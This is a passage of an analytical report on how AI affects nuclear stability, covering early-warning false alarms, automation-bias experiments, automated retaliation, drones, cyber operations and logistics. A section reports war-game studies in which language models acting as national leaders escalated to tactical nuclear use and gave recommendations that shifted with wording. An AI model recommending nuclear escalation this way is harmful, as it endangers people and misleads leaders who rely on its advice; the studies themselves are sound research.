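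None of these nuclear uses of AI is currently a priority for the Pentagon, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). It is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and has used it to support operations in Iran. Most of the evidence on nuclear uses therefore comes from older automated systems, laboratory experiments and simulated crises.

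### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, suspected a fault, partly because the number of missiles was suspiciously low and the early-warning radars had not picked them up (War on the Rocks). He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested (Chatham House, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025). Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, but his superiors still reprimanded him for not following protocol.

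This story only partly supports the view that a human should make the decision, though many writers on nuclear AI use it to argue for that. A program could have applied Petrov's first two reasons by counting the missiles and comparing the satellite's report with a radar's. The first reason could also have misled him, because an enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership might have begun with only a few missiles.

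His third reason is harder to automate, because it was about whether to trust the system at all. A program can estimate its own accuracy, but the estimate may be badly wrong in conditions its designers did not foresee. The US Air Force's target-recognition program, for example, reported high confidence even when most of its answers were wrong.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. Suppose that the chance of an attack in a given hour is *p* = 1 in 1,000,000, that the system detects a real attack with probability *d* = 99.9 percent, and that it gives a false alarm in *f* = 1 of every 100,000 hours without an attack. The chance that an alarm is real is then

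*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) ≈ 9 percent.

In a billion such hours there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 999 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. If AI cut the false alarms to about 1,000, about half of all alarms would be real.

| Case | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | 9% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 50% |
| Perfect detection, same false alarms | 9% |
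| Attack 100 times more likely beforehand | 91% |
| Starting figures, and radar also reports an attack | 99% |
| Starting figures, but radar reports nothing | 0.1% |

The last two rows assume a radar that detects 99 percent of real attacks, gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000 and errs independently of the satellite. Adding even this mediocre radar helps more than improving the satellite system tenfold. The last row roughly matches Petrov's situation, although a radar that shows no missiles is good evidence against an attack only once they should have come within its range.

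In a crisis, leaders are more likely to believe an alarm, even if the warning system has not changed. If they think an attack is 100 times more likely than the usual one in a million, they will treat an alarm as 91 percent likely to be real. They may be right. But if they have misjudged their enemy and the chance of an attack has not risen, nine out of ten such alarms will be false.

### Scarce data and false signals

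Engineers cannot easily confirm that a system is as reliable as these figures assume. To show with 95 percent confidence that it gives fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 hours, they would need to run it for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one. For the improved system, they would need about 340 years. They can speed this up by replaying recorded sensor data, but the recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred. This test would have missed the fault that caused Petrov's false alarm if nobody had recorded sunlight hitting clouds at the angle that triggered it.

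Data on real attacks are scarcer still. Developers can use satellite data from missile tests and space launches to train a program to recognize a single launch, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) add in *Delegating Destruction* that the workings of machine learning are hard to inspect, so it could make errors that would be less likely in a rule-based system.

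An enemy could also create a false signal deliberately, as could a third party trying to start a war between two others. Separate satellite and radar sensors are a good defence against this, since an attacker would have to deceive both at once. But if a single AI program combines their data before an officer sees it, one deception or software error could corrupt the whole picture. The two sources would then appear to the officer to agree, though they were no longer independent.

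Speed can be stabilising. Suppose a missile's flight lasts about thirty minutes, and people take ten of those to assess an alarm while software takes two. Leaders gain eight minutes, which they could use to wait for the radar, telephone the other capital or decide to do nothing yet. Schwartz and Horowitz note that software helps less against a country with few missiles, because there is less data to process.

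Whether leaders get the extra time depends on military planners, who might keep it for deliberation or use it to make leaders decide sooner. If one automated system reacts to another, nobody may have time to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, and although the market recovered, a state cannot take back a nuclear launch.

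### Whether people check the machine

Fewer false alarms make war less likely only if people do not come to trust the warnings too much as a result. In an illustrative example, an early-warning system gives a false alarm about once in 11 years, and an improved version does so about once in 114 years. If leaders would launch in response to 1 percent of the original system's false alarms, they would launch by mistake about once in 1,140 years. If they trusted the improved system enough to launch on 20 percent of its false alarms, they would do so about once in 570 years, or twice as often.

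*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on the subject in 1999. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or when a gauge went into the red. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six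 others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events (3 percent). Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), although the correct reading was on the screen. Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. That trade-off is worthwhile in most jobs, but not in nuclear warning if the aid's rare errors are the ones that start a war.

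The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. This fits poorly with Horowitz's model of how trust in a technology changes over time, in which the danger comes from users who think a system works better than it does. People can apparently underrate a system's accuracy and still rely on it instead of checking for themselves.

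A follow-up experiment tested ways to reduce automation bias. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the second person made no measurable difference. Ordering students to verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no measurable difference either. Students who were taught about automation bias obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs is troubling because nuclear procedures often rely on a second person. However, it may exaggerate the problem, since the experimenters gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to do at the same time.

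Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine in a simulated flight because of a false fire message. They had just heard that five other indicators of a fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

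### Experience with AI and military training

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the question using a military task and a much larger sample. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each person did this ten times, with 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most rounds, participants then received advice that was randomly correct or incorrect, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

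People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They had a 25 percent chance of doing so, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least about AI and 16 percent for those with the most knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

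Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers much less often than the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when the survey described the adviser as well tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians. In rounds where people could check the advice against the picture, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 percent of the trials analysed.

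Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be part of the reason. Some of the difference has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent, which is close to chance, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

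Officers can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, by rejecting a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although, by Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries that relied heavily on automated settings misidentified friendly aircraft, and three people died. Officers therefore need to know when a particular machine is likely to be wrong, and telling them to trust machines less would not be enough. But they get very few chances to learn this from a nuclear warning system.

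### Language models in simulated crises

A leader who asks a language model what to do next is asking a much broader question than the fairly narrow one an officer watching for missiles has to answer. The leader also has no instrument readings to check the answer against. Researchers have begun to test what models recommend.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models that have since been superseded (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty options that ranged from complete surrender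 to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Opponents de-escalated after nuclear threats and strikes only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices further.

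GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never won in games without a deadline, but when the scenario set one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of them. Payne acknowledges that other features of the scenarios may explain some of this difference, because each deadline was tied to a particular story and did not vary separately.

The rules also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with a large enough territorial lead won outright. Models could infer from the changes in territory that restraint was making them lose. Payne interprets the results as evidence that models do not share the human taboo against nuclear use. The results are at least as good evidence that models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards it.

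*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler and much larger test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation in a crisis and the rest on arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to the scenarios. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, which produced 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

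The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 percent of responses for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and up to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats, since no model chose nuclear use in as many as 2 percent of its responses. The wording and the country both mattered:

- Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear options was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines.
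- Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The increase was not statistically significant for the other five models.
- All five runs of the same prompt gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

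Consistent answers did not guarantee restraint. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, but it also had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9 percent.

### Why the two simulations differ so much

Nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of Payne's games but in under 2 percent of responses in the other study, partly because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single responses. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of the games would have included it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring and from each side's escalation provoking the other. Differences between models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

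The earlier paper *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. The two 2026 studies have no human comparison, so nobody can tell whether a 10 percent rate of nuclear threats is higher or lower than experts would choose in the same scenarios.

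The simulations are useful as a warning that an AI adviser's recommendations can vary, not as a forecast of what it would do in a real crisis. An official who tells a model that time is running out may receive a more forceful recommendation without realising that the phrase caused it, and a colleague who asks the same question a minute later may receive a different recommendation. A government's system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and people would read its output before acting. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues do not endorse it either.

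A careful staff could use this instability by asking a question many times with varied details and telling the leader how much the answers disagreed, but a hurried staff would ask only once. None of these studies measured how advice changes the leader's decision, which matters most. Research on automation bias gives reason to worry that leaders would rely on the advice too much, but a president deciding whether to start a war will probably think harder than a student watching a gauge in an experiment.

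### From Perimeter to automated threats

The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is the best-known case of automated retaliation, although a person still made the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz write that once someone had switched it on, sensors monitored Soviet territory for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If the sensors detected an explosion and the link to the leadership was down, launch authority passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

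A system like Perimeter could make a crisis safer. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if the first missiles kill him has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, and can wait to see whether anything explodes. Perimeter would have ignored a false satellite warning like the one in 1983, because it responded to explosions, not satellite reports. But if a nuclear accident had coincided with a failure of communications, an isolated officer might have believed that a war had begun.

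Perimeter was defensive. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry more about a state that automates its threats in order to seize something. Strategists compare such a contest to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel, and lets the other driver see this, should win. A computer that launches automatically could have the same effect, because fear of the consequences would not stop it.

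The two researchers tested this idea on the British public and on members of Parliament. Their scenario was set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version people control the launch, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack.

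| Study | Does automation make the threat more believable? | Does it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes: estimated chance of nuclear use 12 points higher | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, against 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | Not to a statistically significant degree |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No: about 39% in both versions | Yes: support for defying him 9 points lower |

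The second study used milder wording. It left out a sentence telling respondents that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision.

The results for members of Parliament are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. If automation works by making a threat more believable, the members who were less willing to defy Putin should also have thought a nuclear strike more likely, but on average they did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the data.

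The experiments probably also overstate how well such a threat would work. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince its enemies that it had given up control, and they would have good reason to suspect a bluff.

### Why a more believable threat may be more dangerous

A believable threat makes an enemy less likely to defy it, but makes disaster more likely if the enemy does. Suppose, for illustration, that NATO would defy an ordinary Russian threat with a probability of 50 percent, and that Russia would then use a nuclear weapon with a probability of 10 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use is 5 percent. A more believable threat would lower that chance only if it made NATO's defiance unlikely enough to offset the greater risk that Russia would follow through.

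Now suppose that Russia automates its response. NATO becomes more cautious, and the chance that it defies the threat is only 30 percent. But the system responds to defiance 90 percent of the time, and there is a 2 percent chance that it launches by mistake even if NATO holds back. The chance of nuclear use is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 28 percent. Automation has made nuclear use more than five times as likely, even though NATO is less likely to fight. For the risk to return to 5 percent, the chance of defiance would have to fall to about 3 percent.

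The effects in the experiments were far smaller than that. Support for defying Putin fell by only 9 points among the members of Parliament, and 42 percent of the public in the first study supported it despite the automated threat. The comparison is rough because survey support doesn't measure the probability that a government will act. But it suggests that a state could gain some bargaining power from an automated threat while making everybody, including itself, less safe. Neither side could back down if both automated their threats.

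Automating retaliation against a nuclear attack is less dangerous in one respect, because an enemy has to do something much more extreme to trigger it. But the states that would gain most from it are those whose leaders or communications might not survive a first strike, and these states may also have the least reliable sensors.

### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. Jensen and colleagues write that Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have also made this commitment "in some form", which leaves only Israel and North Korea among the nuclear-armed states. Schwartz and Horowitz, however, wrote in January 2026 that Russia had made no such pledge. They probably disagree about how explicit a statement must be to count.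 The disagreement matters a good deal because Russia is the state in the Estonian scenario and inherited Perimeter.

The pledges address only the last of the three points at which AI enters nuclear command and control. They would rule out the automatic launch in the Estonian scenario, but they don't obviously rule out Perimeter, which left the final decision to an officer in a bunker. They also allow a president to decide after seeing only an alarm assessed by AI and a list of options drafted by AI.

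SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that states do not share a definition of human control. A system with a human "in the loop" usually needs a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. In a thirty-minute crisis, a state could keep humans only "on the loop" and still maintain that they were in control.

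The broader Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers how people use AI advice. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It urges them to train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it leaves the content of the training to each state. A government might only order its officers to verify the AI's advice, an instruction that made no measurable difference in Skitka's experiment.

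## Autonomous weapons, cyber operations and logistics in conventional war

Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches leave armed forces free to use AI almost everywhere else. Most drones, hacking tools and logistics software have no direct connection to nuclear weapons. They can still affect whether nuclear weapons are used by making a rival fear for its nuclear forces or lose a conventional war.

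### Faster wars

Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out the worry that AI will speed up conventional fighting so much that states loosen their control over nuclear weapons. The argument begins with the claim that militaries want AI so that they can operate at what former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work called "machine speed" and act before an opponent has decided what to do. AI can speed up choosing targets and passing orders, but it does much less to speed up the movement of fuel and ammunition. The war in Ukraine has lasted for years despite heavy use of drones on both sides.

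The argument also depends on leaders fearing that they could lose too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. A fast battlefield defeat is not enough to create that time pressure, because a government with nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea can lose a province in three days and still take a month to decide how to respond. The fear makes most sense where a conventional offensive could quickly reach the leaders, their communications or their nuclear weapons.

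The next step in the argument is that frightened leaders choose launch on warning or pre-delegation over safer remedies, such as better shelters and spare communications. Trinkunas and Lin list both postures among the ways states may respond to new threats to their nuclear forces. Both are tempting because changing orders costs far less than building submarines, although leaders generally dislike giving up control. Hardly anyone disputes the last step, that these postures make a mistaken or unauthorised launch more likely.

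Horowitz replies that countries already allow for conventional defeat in their nuclear war plans. These plans often assume that the war has gone badly and time is short, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This is a good reason to doubt that faster wars will force states into new postures, but it is less reassuring about nuclear use. If a plan calls for nuclear weapons when the army collapses, a collapse in four days rather than forty leaves much less time to negotiate. Horowitz also accepts that his reply is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems.

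Like faster missiles, AI leaves people less time to make decisions. Horowitz thinks AI differs because people are also tempted to leave judgement to an algorithm, and are more likely to do so when hurried.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Uncrewed weapons might also make crises calmer, because a state that loses only a machine has no deaths to avenge. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

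Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the idea with 28 people who had military experience, divided at random into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. For four teams, the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone; for the other three, it was crewed, and all four people aboard had died.

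None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three teams that had lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. Two of the teams that had lost a crew also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

The result was unlikely to be luck, even with only seven games. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that all three would get the crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. On average, they chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

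Drones do not necessarily make escalation less likely overall, because states may shoot them down more often. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another war game. If shootdowns became four times as common and each was a third as likely to lead to strikes, strikes would rise by a third. According to Space Daily, his later book says drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder", giving states more ways to confront each other without risking lives.

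The seven games covered only the side that lost the aircraft. A nuclear-armed state that finds a drone over its missile bases will care much more about what the drone saw than about whether it had a crew. The drone in the games was also remotely piloted. If an autonomous drone killed people by mistake, the victims' government would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

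### Swarms

Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is more concerned about swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate their movements. A single cheap drone is little threat to an advanced fighter, but hundreds together might overwhelm even the air defences along China's coast. Johnson describes four missions that swarms could carry out:

- finding and tracking mobile missile launchers and the command systems that support them;
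- helping conventional or nuclear missiles hit their targets and get past defences;
- disabling air and missile defences, or jamming warning systems, before a larger attack;
- hunting submarines with uncrewed vessels and aircraft.

The attack on defences is probably the most relevant to a conventional war, because an attacker would have ordinary military reasons for it. Suppose a state sends a swarm to destroy radars so that its bombers can reach an airfield. If the same radars protect a missile base, the defender may conclude that its missiles are the next target, even if the attacker has no interest in them, and feel pressure to use them before losing them. Johnson expects weaker nuclear states to feel this pressure most.

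Submarine hunting is a weaker example. Johnson reports much the same objections as Fetter and Sankaran, about sensors, batteries and the size of the ocean. But he also cites John Gower, a British rear admiral, who thinks a fairly even spread of sensors might allow a workable search without covering the whole ocean.

Johnson offers scenarios without testing them or estimating how many drones each mission would need. He also describes defensive uses, such as a wall of drones that absorbs incoming missiles or decoys that draw them off course. A swarm that protected launchers in this way could make their owner less nervous. He accepts that wars were already getting faster, and nuclear and conventional systems more mixed, without AI, but he thinks AI amplifies these trends.

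### Nuclear weapons without crews

The autonomy that lets a conventional drone patrol alone could also guide a craft that carries nuclear weapons. One example is Russia's Poseidon, which is closer to a torpedo than to a submarine and could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast, then strike quickly. The United States, by contrast, planned to keep its B-21 bomber crewed.

A bomber is also easier to call back than a weapon deep underwater. The bomber can take off in a crisis, wait, and return if the crisis passes, and its crew can question an order that makes no sense. The underwater weapon is hard to reach by radio, so its owner must either restrict what it can do without fresh orders or accept that it may miss an order to stop.

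Uncrewed nuclear-armed craft make most sense for a country with few nuclear weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that nuclear powers might use them to strengthen a second strike. Suppose a country has four crewed submarines that each spend a quarter of their time at sea. On average one is on patrol, and an enemy that finds it has located every submarine outside port. If uncrewed craft could spend three-quarters of their time at sea, four of them would keep an average of three on patrol. The country would then have less reason to fire early in a crisis.

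That benefit depends on the craft staying hidden and following commands. The argument for these craft is also weaker for Russia because its arsenal is so large. Horowitz expects most countries to avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons if they would weaken control, but admits that Russia is a large exception.

### Entanglement and spying

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, communications or bases, so that an attack on one threatens the other. In a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side might attack the other's command and communications systems simply to win the conventional fight. Acton (2019) warns in *For Better or for Worse* that such attacks would also weaken nuclear command, because some of these systems serve nuclear forces too.

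The United States uses some of its early-warning and communications systems for both nuclear and conventional operations. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, according to *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020). Misreading an attack on these shared systems could be very serious, since American policy in 2018 explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems.

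Hacking makes the problem worse because spying and attack often begin in the same way. Before most cyberattacks, the intruder gets into a network early, learns how it works and may leave software there for later. A spy does much the same, and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) points out that the network's operator often can't tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

Suppose that in a crisis Chinese technicians find American software in a network that carries orders to missile units. The Americans may only want to know whether China is preparing to launch, but China's leaders may have to decide how to respond before the technicians can work out what the software does. Even software that only copies data might reveal where the launchers are, and the weakness that let it in could also let in an attack. Acton adds that finding an intruder in its network proves to a state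 that a defence has failed, whereas it usually doesn't know whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.

A hostile program can also spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one, or come from someone other than the suspected attacker. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

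Acton doubts that any cyberattack could permanently disable a country's nuclear command. He thinks it could be a "pause button" at best, because a state with enough time would find other ways to send its orders. But a state might still remove electronic locks from its weapons for fear that an enemy could hack them, or give launch authority to the many junior officers who can pass on an order without electronic communications.

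The evidence so far is less worrying than these arguments. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) reviews studies of past incidents, wars, games and surveys, which find no link between cyber operations and more violent crises. Trinkunas and Lin report that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. But neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons, and there is no comparable record of intrusions into nuclear command networks.

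Schneider had earlier argued that centralised networks make crises more dangerous, and now links different network designs to different routes to nuclear use. Relying on a few central hubs makes a deliberate first strike more attractive, but if conventional forces share those hubs, inadvertent escalation becomes the main risk. Spreading a shared network over many small nodes makes it hard to knock out but also hard to understand, which makes accidents more likely.

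AI makes such networks stronger in some ways and more vulnerable in others. It can combine data from so many sensors that losing one hardly matters, but this tends to happen in a few large centres. An intruder who secretly altered data there could leave officers unsure whether to trust anything on their screens. Schneider considers this more likely and more dangerous than an attack that shuts a centre down.

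### A war game about hacking nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to test how people behave when somebody can hack a nuclear command system. The 580 players, who included military officers, officials, academics and students, formed 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed the region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

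The researchers randomly gave each team a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own system that the enemy could exploit, both, or neither. They described the hack and the weakness in almost identical words. In each case the attack would probably succeed and prevent nuclear launches, but nobody knew for how long.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
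|---|---|---|
| A hack only | 41% | 21% |
| A hack and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, no team with only a weakness used them, though these teams should have been the quickest to do so if fear of being disarmed were the main danger. Many of their players said the weakness made them more cautious, in some cases because they doubted their own weapons would work.

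Teams were much bolder about what they could do to the enemy. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks. Of these, 20 relied on hacking, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only 4 did not use it. Over 30 percent of the teams that had no hack included one in their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in hacking is a greater danger than fear of it.

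One worrying effect of the weakness was that some teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating it or delegating launch authority, as the argument about faster wars predicts. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a hack alone could have started a nuclear war.

Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons. All of them had a hack, which is hard to explain by chance, but the gap between 21 and 11 percent comes to about three teams. The researchers also deliberately made the hack more powerful than a real one would probably be. The game could not test Acton's main concern, how a state reacts when it unexpectedly discovers an intruder, because there was no live opponent and players knew about any weakness from the start.

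### When AI finds the flaws

By 2026 AI models could find flaws in software far faster than human specialists. Attackers can use them to look for ways into a network, and defenders can use them to look for flaws to repair. Who benefits depends largely on how quickly the defender can make repairs. A company can update a phone app overnight, but a military has to test any change to a system that carries launch orders. An attacker who finds a flaw also still needs a route into the network, which may have no connection to the internet.

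Faster discovery could also shorten the useful life of each hack. An attacker who expects the defender to repair a flaw next week has a reason to exploit it this week. Schneider and colleagues cite Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay's related argument that a brief cyber advantage may push a state to use its other forces before the advantage disappears. Defenders who search their networks more thoroughly will also find more old intrusions, some of them during a crisis.

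But constant repairs would make attackers less sure that a hack would work. This doubt could be valuable, because confidence in hacking went together with the most aggressive plans in the war game. A nuclear-armed state therefore has good reason to do most of its searching and repairing in peacetime, when finding an intruder is less alarming.

### Logistics and the conventional balance

If AI's effect on stability varies by application, some widespread uses should have almost no effect, and logistics is a good test of this. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, reported that American defence and intelligence agencies were already using AI to analyse data for logistics, planning and transport, and treated these uses as separate from fighting. A rival that learned about a program for predicting truck engine failures would have little reason to change its nuclear posture,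 because the program does not find missiles, interpret warnings or order a launch.

A few of these uses affect nuclear forces directly, and some of the effects are helpful. Better maintenance could keep more missile submarines at sea. Davis also describes computer models, improved by AI, that help confirm without test explosions that American nuclear weapons still work. But a database showing where missile launchers collect their spare parts would be very useful to a spy.

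Logistics could matter more through its effect on conventional strength. Suppose 60 of an air force's 100 aircraft are ready to fly on a given day, and better maintenance raises that to 70. At the old readiness rate, the air force would need about 17 more aircraft to have 70 ready. Davis suggests that many tactical gains from AI could add up to a strategic one, although his example is finding and attacking missile batteries.

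A large enough gain in conventional strength from AI could affect nuclear use because, as *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains, states may turn to nuclear weapons when they can't win a conventional war. NATO planned to do so for much of the Cold War, when it expected Soviet forces to overrun its armies in Europe. A state might rely more on nuclear threats if AI made its rival much stronger, but would need them less if AI helped it defend itself against a stronger rival.

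Better trucks or more spare parts would have the same effect, so this risk has little to do with AI in particular. Logistics software also improves an army gradually, and rivals can adopt similar software, which would cancel much of the advantage. By contrast, both sides become less secure when each gets better at finding the other's missiles.

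## How analysts choose one application to stand for AI

Software that predicts breakdowns in army trucks and software that searches for missile launchers are both military AI. An analyst who studied only the truck software would probably conclude that AI hardly matters to strategic stability, while one who studied only the launcher software would probably be alarmed. Nobody can examine every use in one article, so most writers look closely at one or two and mention the rest briefly. A *representative application* is the one an analyst examines to generalize about AI's effect. This choice strongly influences the conclusion, yet writers often explain it in only a sentence.

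### The reasons analysts give

Chyba expects AI's effects to vary widely between applications, then turns to one of them, the satellite tracking of mobile missiles. He chooses it because an example makes the discussion concrete and because this one "has attracted particular attention". He doesn't claim that it is typical. He covers one other military use of AI, automated retaliation, but only as a possible American response to new Russian weapons.

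Chyba drew his examples of technologies, including AI itself, from the US defence secretary Jim Mattis's testimony to the Senate in April 2018. Mattis was listing technologies that would let the United States "fight and win wars of the future". Someone who asked which technologies might prevent a nuclear war could have produced a different list.

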